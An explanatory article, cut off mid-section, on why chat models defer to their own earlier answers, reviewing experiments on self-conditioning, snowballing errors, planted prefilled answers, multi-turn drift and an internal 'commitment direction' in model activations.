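# Why language models defer to their own earlier answers in a conversation

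## How a chat model comes to read its own answers

A large language model is a program that uses the words so far to estimate which word comes next. A chat model is a language model trained further to hold conversations. Each time a chat model replies, its input is the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and those replies affect what it writes. This usually helps. For example, when someone asks for a shorter version of a cover letter, the model can work from the letter it already wrote. But an early mistake also stays in the conversation, and the model may repeat it or build on it.

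*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, for a research paper on novels with child narrators written after *Huckleberry Finn*. Qwen3's paper listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among its examples, though both narrators are adult women. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither novel and asked for an abstract of it. Qwen3's abstract included a methodology section that named both novels among the key texts. When Huang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder and reran the request, neither novel appeared. One rerun is weak evidence, since a model's wording varies from run to run, but the repeated titles make it fairly clear that the error came from Qwen3's earlier paper.

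A model might go on from its own mistake like this because it had committed itself to those examples and stood by them. It might also do so because the list was already in the text, and key novels named once in a text tend to be named again. Researchers use both kinds of description. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes "a drive to maintain consistency with prior commitments". *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) suggests that training teaches models to produce continuations that fit the preceding text. The two descriptions may be compatible, since good text prediction might look like a drive for consistency from outside. Telling them apart requires a careful look at what the model reads.

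### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software running the model picks one token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 300-token reply takes 300 such steps, and from the second step onward the input includes the model's own output.

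A model can build on its own mistake before the user responds. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a separate conversation, the same model correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. The wrong answer was already in the text when GPT-4 began its explanation, and an explanation of why 9677 is prime would have been odd after it.

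Developers train chat models in stages. In the first, the model learns the distribution of language from a large body of text, which, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, inevitably contains errors and half-truths. This produces a base model, which continues documents. If someone gives it half an interview, it will write the interviewer's next question as well as the answer. To get an instruction-tuned model, such as a commercial chat model, developers train the base model further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its output, until it reliably answers as an assistant would. If base models also defer to their earlier answers, training a model to be an assistant cannot be the whole cause.

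Many experiments on this subject measure how much more probable an answer becomes when something in the text changes. Percentages are awkward for this because a probability can rise 30 points from 50% to 80%, but it can't rise another 30 from there. Researchers therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives an answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. A probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39, and adding another 1.39 raises the probability to about 94%.

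Log-odds are also easy to obtain. When a question has only two possible answers, *a* and *b*, the log-odds of *a* are the model's score for *a* minus its score for *b*, so a researcher can calculate them from the model's output without asking the model how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues got their confidence figures in much this way, after dividing the scores by a constant (3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller models), which brought the model's confidence closer to how often it was right.

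### What carries over from one reply to the next

A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next token. In a chat, the context normally opens with a system prompt, where the application's developer sets out the model's role and rules. The user may never see this prompt. It is followed by user turns, which hold what the person wrote, and assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. Special markers show where each turn starts and stops. Anthropic trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns, and a model replies by filling in the next assistant turn.

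The model keeps nothing between replies. Training fixed its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a conversation does not change them. Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it text and get text back. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. Both companies also offer services that store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The stored text still goes into the model's context, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier text in a chain of responses as new input.

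The model therefore cannot recall an answer once a developer deletes it from the history. The context, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to "working memory", also has a fixed capacity. When a long conversation approaches that limit, software can condense the older part into a summary, and the model then reads the summary instead of its original answers.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, trying approaches and checking results, but it may not see those steps in later turns. The user sees only a summary of them or nothing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a scheme for the GPT-5.5 generation in which questions and answers carry over to the next turn but the reasoning does not. OpenAI has since added an option that puts the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the context of some models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Opus models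 from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and Sonnet models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward keep their earlier reasoning by default, while older ones keep only the reasoning from the current turn.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it if the developer switches to another model that cannot read it, moves the conversation to another account, or changes an earlier message. Anthropic ties each block of reasoning on its newest models to everything that came before it, so if a researcher rewrites an early answer, the service either rejects the request or discards the reasoning from later turns.

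Whether a model can read the reasons for its earlier answer depends on the model, the settings and what has happened to the conversation since. Sometimes it has the full working, but if it has only a line such as "the answer is b", it must either work the question out again or accept b.

### Who wrote the assistant's words

The developer supplies the conversation history and can therefore make it up. Anthropic states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. A prefilled answer is text that an experimenter puts into an assistant turn as if the model had written it. For example, in one task, Kumaran and colleagues always showed the model a wrong answer in place of the one it had given.

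Prefilling can also supply just the opening of the reply the model is about to write. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer starts the reply with "The answer is (" and an older Claude model adds the letter C, for Formicidae. Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject prefilled openings, so an experimenter who wants to plant an answer in a conversation with one of them has to put it in an earlier turn.

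Prefilling separates a text's position in the conversation from its source, which normally go together. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models judge their own actions, varies the two independently. It describes the source with terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. Text is on-policy if the model now reading it generated it, and off-policy if it came from somewhere else, such as another model or a human author. Whether the model or someone else wrote a piece of code, it can appear in an assistant turn, or a researcher can paste it into a user turn and ask the model for an opinion on it.

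The source of a text could matter even to a model with no memory. A model's own text is made of tokens it found fairly probable, and other people's text often isn't, so the wording can carry a trace of where it came from. The text's place in the conversation can matter too. When Huang and colleagues filled the assistant turns of some conversations with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised in one reply for its earlier answers, calling them "unrelated garbage text", although it had written none of them. That is an anecdote, but it shows why results from prefilled answers may not carry over to answers a model actually gave. Huang and colleagues used the replies already stored in their conversation datasets for their main comparisons, and ran a separate version in which each model's own replies went back into its context.

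### Deference as a comparison

A model that gives the same answer twice may have been influenced by its first answer, or it may have reached the same result independently. Telling which happened requires asking the same question with the same information, once with the earlier answer visible and once with it hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's final answers when it could and couldn't see its first answer. They asked the model a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of a town called Ban Pa Sak is (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3. They then presented the exchange again, either with the model's answer ("My answer is b") or with "xx" in place of the letter, and asked for a final answer. In the simplest version, the follow-up message contained no new evidence. Hiding the first answer would be hard to do with people, because they remember giving it. With a model, a researcher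 can record the first answer and the confidence behind it, then ask the question again without either in the model's context.

Deference to an earlier answer is the change in a model's reply that is due to that answer being visible, with everything else held fixed. In log-odds,

deference = (log-odds of repeating the answer when it is visible) − (log-odds of repeating it when it is hidden).

If a model picks b again 80% of the time when its first answer is hidden and 94% of the time when it is visible, its deference, measured as the difference in log-odds, is about 1.4. The hidden condition is essential because models switch answers even without pressure. The software picks tokens partly at random, and small changes in wording can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Some studies instead report how often the model changes its answer, or how many problems it gets right.

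Under this definition, a model defers if it keeps an earlier answer because it can see it, whether that answer is correct or wrong, so the term doesn't imply a fault.

Holding everything else fixed is hard, and researchers handle it in different ways. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, compares a model that reads (*u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂, *r*₂, *u*₃) with one that reads only (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃), where *u* is a user message and *r* is a reply. Removing the replies also shortens the context and moves the messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to what the replies said. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replace each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and in another condition repeat the word to match the original reply's length. The "xx" used by Kumaran and colleagues barely changes the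 length, but their follow-up message has to explain the missing letter, so its wording differs between the two conditions.

In a live conversation, users react to what the model says, so a different reply would have drawn a different response. Li and colleagues remove this effect by replaying the user's recorded messages word for word, whatever the model now writes. But some recorded messages depend on replies that the experimenter has hidden. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user who had asked for references wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model cannot know what "the second one" was. Hiding a long reply can also remove useful calculations. In such cases the comparison measures lost information as well as deference, so short answers to self-contained questions give the cleanest results.

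Deference is easy to confuse with sycophancy, self-preference and self-consistency decoding. Sycophancy is yielding to the user, which can move a model away from its own earlier answer as easily as toward it. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text in its own style when it compares several texts, whereas deference concerns a single answer and whether the model can see it. In self-consistency decoding, software samples many separate answers to one question and takes the most common one, without the model rereading any of them.

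Four accounts of why models defer are worth testing. In the continuation account, the model treats its earlier answer as evidence about what text comes next and predicts accordingly. In the commitment account, having given an answer makes the model hold to it more firmly than the text alone would warrant. The other two accounts, cognitive dissonance and self-perception, come from theories about people. Under cognitive dissonance, a model would change its attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it. Under self-perception, it would infer its attitude from its own recorded behaviour, much as an outside observer would.

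## Continuation: the earlier answer as evidence about what comes next

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a writer usually knows more than they have written so far. Someone who begins a travel article by calling a town cheap has probably been there, so the hotel prices later in the article will probably be low. To predict such text well, a program has to use each sentence as evidence of what is true and who is writing. According to the continuation account, a chat model does the same with its own words. After GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime, the most likely next words were what someone who had found a factor would write.

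The idea fits in one formula. Let *h* stand for a hidden fact, something the text leaves unstated that affects what comes next, such as which answer is right or how careful the speaker is. For a good predictor,

P(next answer | text) = Σₕ P(next answer | *h*, text) × P(*h* | text).

This sums the probability of the next answer under each possible *h*, weighted by the probability of *h* given the text so far. An earlier answer can change the weights, because people mostly answer A when A is true. It can also affect the next answer directly, as when someone who has to give another example avoids the one they just gave. The hidden fact may be the speaker's character, which makes the account similar to self-perception. A neural network need not compute the sum step by step, and whether it relies on an internal direction shared by many questions is a separate issue.

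### The prize and the frog

Treating earlier words as evidence works well when a model is reading, but it fails once the model starts to write. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how with a small game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

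In every record, the box the expert opens contains the prize, so the model predicts the expert's results perfectly. Once the record shows that the expert opened box 1, the model predicts a prize. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks either box with equal probability. Its own pick then appears in the record where the expert's used to be, and the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, even though it will get the frog half the time.

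The model conditioned on its choice when it should have intervened. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices how long the sprinkler has been running can infer something about the time of year, because the season affects how much people water. A farmer who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season from doing so. To condition on an action is to treat it as evidence about hidden facts, and to intervene is to treat it as something one did that reveals nothing about them. The usual notation for an intervention is do(*a*):

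conditioning: P(*h* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)

intervening: P(*h* | do(*a*)) = P(*h*)

What happens after the action still counts as evidence. The model can infer where the prize is from seeing a frog in box 1, and a user's correction is informative even if the answer it corrects was a guess. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the copy that the brain keeps of its own motor commands, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

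They apply the same argument to language models, where the "actions" are the words the model produces. In their example, a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it twice, saying the menu is tacos, and each time the assistant agrees but then goes back to cheeseburgers. This happens because its first sentence is still in the text, and the model treats it as written by someone who knew the menu. The error should be small when the conversation already establishes the hidden fact (here, the menu) and large when it doesn't.

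### A speaker who is right nine times out of ten

The frog game looks artificial because of its certainty, so this example adds some noise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and before anyone speaks, A has a 0.6 probability of being true. The model has learned from informed speakers who name the true answer 90% of the time. It therefore predicts A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and when its turn comes it answers A 58% of the time.

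Suppose the model answers A. If it conditions on that answer, the probability that A is true rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The probability that it answers A when someone asks again rises from 0.58 to 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1, or about 0.84. If it instead treats the answer as an intervention, neither probability changes.

| First answer | How often | A is true (conditioning) | Next answer is A (conditioning) | A is true (intervening) | Next answer is A (intervening) |
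|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Over thousands of these conversations, the second answer would be A 58% of the time whether or not the model conditions on its first answer. But within each conversation, conditioning raises the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave first. The second answer then matches the first in 82% of conversations, up from 51%. The model gives its own first answer an average probability of 0.90, but that answer is right 52% of the time.

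Deference, measured in log-odds, is 1.37 after an A and 1.62 after a B. It is stronger after B, the answer the model was less likely to give, because B would be the more surprising answer from an informed speaker.

Feedback does not always correct the error quickly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In the model, an expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran three twenty-round games with conditioning and three with intervening. In two of the three conditioning games, the model settled on a wrong machine. In one of these, it chose the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In all three intervening games, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end. Six games are only an illustration, but they show that a run of a model's own choices can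 outweigh a fair amount of contrary evidence.

### When an earlier answer deserves weight

Conditioning on an earlier answer is a mistake only if the answer carries no information that the model now lacks. In the worked example it carries none, because the model in effect rolled a weighted die. Suppose instead that the model first wrote out a page of reasoning, that such reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and that the software then dropped the reasoning and kept the answer. A is now 93% likely to be true, and a model that ignored its earlier answer would discard useful evidence. If the reasoning were right only 70% of the time, the figure would be 78%. The right amount of deference depends on how the model produced the answer, and the record of that may no longer be in its context.

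Some tasks call for relying on earlier output. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, process a ledger one record at a time and number each record. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own earlier numbers, at about step 100, to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The task amounts to adding one to the previous number, so continuing from that number seems reasonable. Serval warns that several mechanisms could produce this behaviour, including a rule of adding one and plain continuation of a pattern.

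Pretraining cannot teach a model to tell its own guesses from informed statements, because someone else wrote all the earlier words in pretraining text, and conditioning on them is correct there. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data or a more capable network would not remove the bias. They propose a different kind of training, in which the trainer picks a hidden fact and reveals it only to an expert. The model predicts what the expert will do next, then takes its own action, which is added to the history. The expert reveals the right action only after that, and the model is penalized more heavily the lower the probability it had assigned to that action. Since the model's own actions never depend on the hidden fact in this setup, it learns not to treat them as evidence.

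The drawback is that an expert must be available for every situation the model ends up in. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, partly resembles this scheme. The model's context during training contains its own words, and the reward depends on getting the task right. Chat models also have markers that show which turns are theirs. So a chat model could in principle have learned to discount its own guesses, but we would need to measure how far it has.

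### Errors in the history of a running sum

The cleanest measurement comes from a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with only the new total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the conversations went on.

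Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of working with a long context. They replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an injected error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level because of the context's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors rose. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, or what look like them.

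The models in this experiment kept answering incorrectly, but they were not repeating a particular wrong answer, since each turn had a new one. This makes sense if the models use earlier answers as evidence of how reliable the speaker is. Suppose a predictor assigns 95% probability to a careful speaker who errs in 1% of turns and 5% to a careless one who errs in 30%. Its predicted error rate is 2.5%. After one error, the probability of the careless speaker rises to 61%, and the predicted error rate rises to 19%.

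If self-conditioning comes from good prediction, larger models should still show it. Size did help in long conversations, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the injected errors increased.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models focus more on getting the task right and less on continuing the text. The models may also approach each turn afresh because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

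Ordinary models told to work step by step still did worse as the injected errors increased. When the researchers deleted the worked steps from earlier turns and left only the answers, these models stopped writing steps at all, which looks very much like continuing a pattern. Telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped one model a good deal, but this works only because a running sum needs nothing older than the last total.

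Keeping a running sum is very different from ordinary use. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated agent failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. An agent that keeps trying the same failed search may be doing so because it can't come up with a better one, rather than because of self-conditioning.

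### Mistakes that a model makes by itself

Experiments with injected errors show that models condition on whatever text appears in their turns, but not how much damage a model's real mistakes do. Zhang and colleagues studied this within single replies in 2023, using 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. They chose questions that a model can't work out in the one step it takes to produce a first word. But GPT-4 opened with Yes or No 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98%. Both were often wrong, and they then justified their wrong answers with false claims. When the researchers put those claims to the same models in new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. For example, GPT-4 had claimed that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it said he attended Bowdoin.

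Both models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Asking them to think step by step before answering made them far more accurate. About 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, though, contained a false claim that followed from an earlier one and that the model could recognise as false elsewhere.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how this snowballing changes with model size, using long factual replies from three families of open models. Larger models started out much more accurate but deteriorated faster. On one set of prompts, the rate of unsupported claims in the smallest Qwen3 model started at 63% and rose by 14% of that value by the end of the reply, which works out at roughly 72%. In the largest, it started at 11% and rose by 153% of that value, to roughly 28%. The title is therefore a little misleading, because the largest model was more reliable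 throughout, even though its error rate grew by a larger proportion.

An unsupported claim also made the next one more likely to be unsupported. Claims that followed an unsupported claim were 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported as those that followed a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The share of claims that were unsupported after a supported claim fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and the gap between that share and the share after an unsupported claim widened from about 6 percentage points to about 21.

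Something other than conditioning may explain part of that gap. A model that has little information about somebody's early career will get several facts about it wrong in a row, whether or not the first mistake is in its context. Chakrabarti limited the comparison to replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which helps, but a single reply can still cover both familiar and obscure topics. A more direct test would hide the first wrong claim and have the model write the next one.

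Another of Chakrabarti's measurements fits the worked example rather well. At the start of an unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty jumped, then fell back by half within a single token. Its disagreement with a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to fall by half, so its confidence recovered faster than its agreement with the reference.

### Planted answers

If an earlier answer acts as evidence, repeating it should add evidence. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting a wrong answer in the assistant's turn, repeating the exchange up to ten times, and then asking the same question once more. The user never objected. On problems about shapes, planted mistakes lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 39%. Smaller open models lost 10–42%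 of their accuracy after one planted mistake and 24–62% after five.

The models mostly repeated the answers they read. On hard science questions with four options, a third of wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. With two planted copies, the share was 45% to 87%, depending on the model, and with ten it was 75% to 99%. The answers also became more uniform. After ten copies, Gemma-2-9B gave the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts, for every question in the sample. Correct planted answers made the responses similarly uniform.

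Nam and colleagues found only weak correlations between how reliably a model solved a problem and how well it did after the planted errors. This seems to count against the continuation account, because a model that is nearly certain of an answer should be hard to move. But the noisy-speaker arithmetic suggests how repeated errors could move it. If a model is 99% sure of the right answer and reads a wrong one from a speaker who is right 90% of the time, it is still 92% sure. If it reads the wrong answer five times and treats each copy as a separate report, its confidence in the right answer drops to 0.2%. Consistent with this, the correlations generally weakened as the number of copies grew. However, treating five copies from one speaker as separate reports is poor reasoning, and the account doesn't by itself explain why a model would do it.

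The effect extended to opinions. Nam and colleagues used 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should monitor their staff, on which each model nearly always took the same side. When the opposite view appeared as the model's own previous answer, 28% of replies switched to it, compared with 18% when the user expressed that view. If the models had only been trying to please the user, the user's view would have changed more replies. The models had never given these earlier answers, so continuation is a simpler explanation than loyalty to their own word. An assistant's earlier opinion is better evidence about its next opinion than a user's is.

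Results for open-ended writing varied more from model to model. With no earlier answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts at a typical prompt. After five copies of one of its own replies, it gave about 8. GPT-4.1 went only from 48 to 46. Something in how developers train language models must therefore affect how much they defer in this sense.

Nam and colleagues tried to train self-conditioning out of three small models. They used reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers, with and without planted mistakes in the training conversations. Training without the mistakes helped little. On a test about other people's beliefs, with three planted mistakes, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40% before training, 48.5% after training without mistakes and 69% after training with them. So reinforcement learning alone probably doesn't explain why thinking models didn't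 show self-conditioning, though their developers used it on a much larger scale.

Training with mistakes made no difference on logical reasoning for Qwen3-4B, and it did not reliably help models correct their own errors over successive attempts. A model that sees only wrong earlier answers in training may also learn to avoid what it said before. That would be a new bias, since an earlier guess is no more evidence against an answer than for it.

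### Losing the thread in long conversations

Users often explain what they want a bit at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models handle well in one message and split them over several. In one task, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only in later messages says how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the same pieces arrived as a list in one message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the tasks lost very little information.

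According to Laban and Hayashi, models answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers. In one condition, the user ended the conversation by restating all the information in a list. GPT-4o scored 77% on this final attempt and 91% when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. Both times, the last message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point difference must come from the conversation before it.

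The reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got just as lost as the others, which seems to contradict the running-sum result. A difference between the tasks may explain this. In a running sum, a model that starts afresh each turn has all the information it needs. When a conversation begins with a vague request, a reasoning model tends to write a longer reply than other models (by a third, on average) and to make more assumptions in it. As in the frog game, these guesses appear where the text would normally contain informed statements, and the model can later confuse them with what the user asked for.

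A 2026 study by Li and colleagues helps estimate how much of the 39% is due to the model's own words. They repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and then replaced the earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Splitting up the task lowered scores by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Replacing the replies recovered 0.027 on average, roughly a seventh of the loss.

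The average effect is small, but blanking had large effects in both directions. In tasks with a right answer, it turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. It helped when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had to write code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is useful. When Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong, blanking most replies made no difference, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether blanking it mattered. Some of the reversals are noise. In a check on 60 of the strongest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs.

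Much of the trouble in long conversations therefore has some other cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. That gap could explain a model's initial mistake, while reliance on its earlier answers explains why it sometimes fails to correct the mistake later.

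### Seven, then three, then nine

In all these experiments, models stick too closely to what is already in their turns, but a critic of the continuation account can point to a case where they do the opposite. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked GPT-4o for a random digit in many separate conversations, and it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When they asked thirty times within one conversation, so that it could see its earlier picks, it gave each digit about 10% of the time. Across all their random-choice questions, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% to 29%. All eight models in the study changed in the same direction on these questions.

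This result is consistent with continuation, which can make words already in the text more or less likely, because in the formula the next answer depends on the earlier text as well as on the hidden fact. For example, people who list random digits rarely write 7 five times in a row, so a good predictor of their lists will predict other digits after a few 7s.

Results on other kinds of question varied with the type of answer. On easy factual questions, GPT-4o gave the right answer every time, as one would expect of a speaker who knows it. When Vo and colleagues asked for a preference, its most common answer fell from 89% to 68% of responses. On questions too hard for it, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, its most common answer fell from 68% to 39%.

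The drop on hard questions is difficult to explain, because Nam and colleagues also asked hard questions repeatedly and their models settled on one answer. The conversation histories may account for the difference. Nam and colleagues planted a history in which the assistant gave the same answer each time, so the likely continuation was that answer again. In the study by Vo and colleagues, GPT-4o chose its own answers, and once those had varied a few times, more variation was the likely continuation. Repeating a question can also suggest that the last answer was wrong.

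This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and because it can explain both repeating and switching, it needs a way to predict which will happen. One test would be to plant varied wrong answers instead of identical ones and see whether the models' answers become more varied. Another would be to give the same transcripts to a base model, or to people, and ask them to write the next line.

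## How one answer steers the next inside the model

A model that is asked the same question twice can repeat its first answer or avoid it. When the second question is different, the model has no earlier answer to copy, but its first answer can still affect its second. The same can happen with people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 68% of people called Al Gore honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, compared with 60% when asked about him just after Bill Clinton. Clinton's rating rose from 50% to 57% when the question about Gore came first.

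Researchers can study a model's internal workings if its weights are public. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Three were base models and 19 were instruction-tuned.

### Is chess a sport?

Armstrong chose 120 subjects (30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups) and wrote six yes/no questions for each kind. Pairing every question about a subject with every other question about it, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs. In the system prompt, Armstrong told the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The first user turn was a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong filled in the assistant's answer as either Yes or No. The next user turn was the second question in the pair, such as "Is chess mainly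 a hobby?" The two versions of each conversation differed in only one token, so any difference in the model's second answer must have come from that token.

Coupling is how far a first answer of Yes instead of No shifts the log-odds of Yes on the second question:

coupling(*q*₁, *q*₂) = log-odds(Yes to *q*₂ | Yes to *q*₁) − log-odds(Yes to *q*₂ | No to *q*₁)

Suppose a model calls chess mainly a hobby 30% of the time after calling it a sport, and 60% of the time after denying that it is one. The log-odds are −0.85 and 0.41, so the coupling is about −1.25. A negative coupling means a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second less likely than a No does. Unlike deference, coupling isn't measured against a conversation with the first answer hidden, so it can't show whether the Yes or the No changed the second answer more.

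In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of Yes on the second question up or down by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by 71 points. These averages include many answers that hardly moved, because in about two-thirds of the pairs the instruction-tuned models gave one answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when it was asked on its own. A shift of 1.25 in log-odds lowers a probability of 99% only to about 97%. Kang found the same problem in one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose answers were almost fixed for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and warns against reading such probabilities as percentages of survey respondents.

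### The mark an answer leaves

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, representing it as a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its results to those numbers instead of replacing them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In an article for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, the source of Armstrong's title.

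Each layer contains attention heads. At each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight, collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the current token's list. Information can move between tokens only in this way, so the inserted Yes can affect the second answer only if attention heads at later tokens collect information from it.

To find out what they pick up, Armstrong recorded the residual stream at the inserted answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other:

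*d*(*q*) = *h*(Yes; *q*) − *h*(No; *q*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers at the answer token after a given layer, and *d* is what Armstrong calls the commitment direction of question *q*. If we treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, *d* is the arrow from the No point to the Yes point.

The arrow for a question depends only on that question, so Armstrong could compute one arrow for "Is chess a sport?" and another for "Is chess mainly a hobby?" and compare them before looking at how the two questions affect each other. Armstrong compared the arrows using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Pairs with more similar arrows tended to have higher coupling. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling, which would be 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if they were unrelated,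 ranged from 0.43 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.85 in Llama-3.1-70B.

These figures come from subjects that were not used to choose the layer. Some of the correlation arises because questions with similar wording have similar arrows, but a correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for the wording and for the model's state just before it answered. Networks with random weights mostly showed almost no correlation, so models learn this relationship.

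### Taking the direction out

A correlation doesn't show that the arrow has any effect, so Armstrong tested this with ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what stops working. Armstrong first averaged the arrows for all the questions into one direction per model. Then, at every token and in all the layers where later tokens pick up the first answer, Armstrong set the amount of that direction in the residual stream to its average in ordinary text and left the rest of the stream unchanged.

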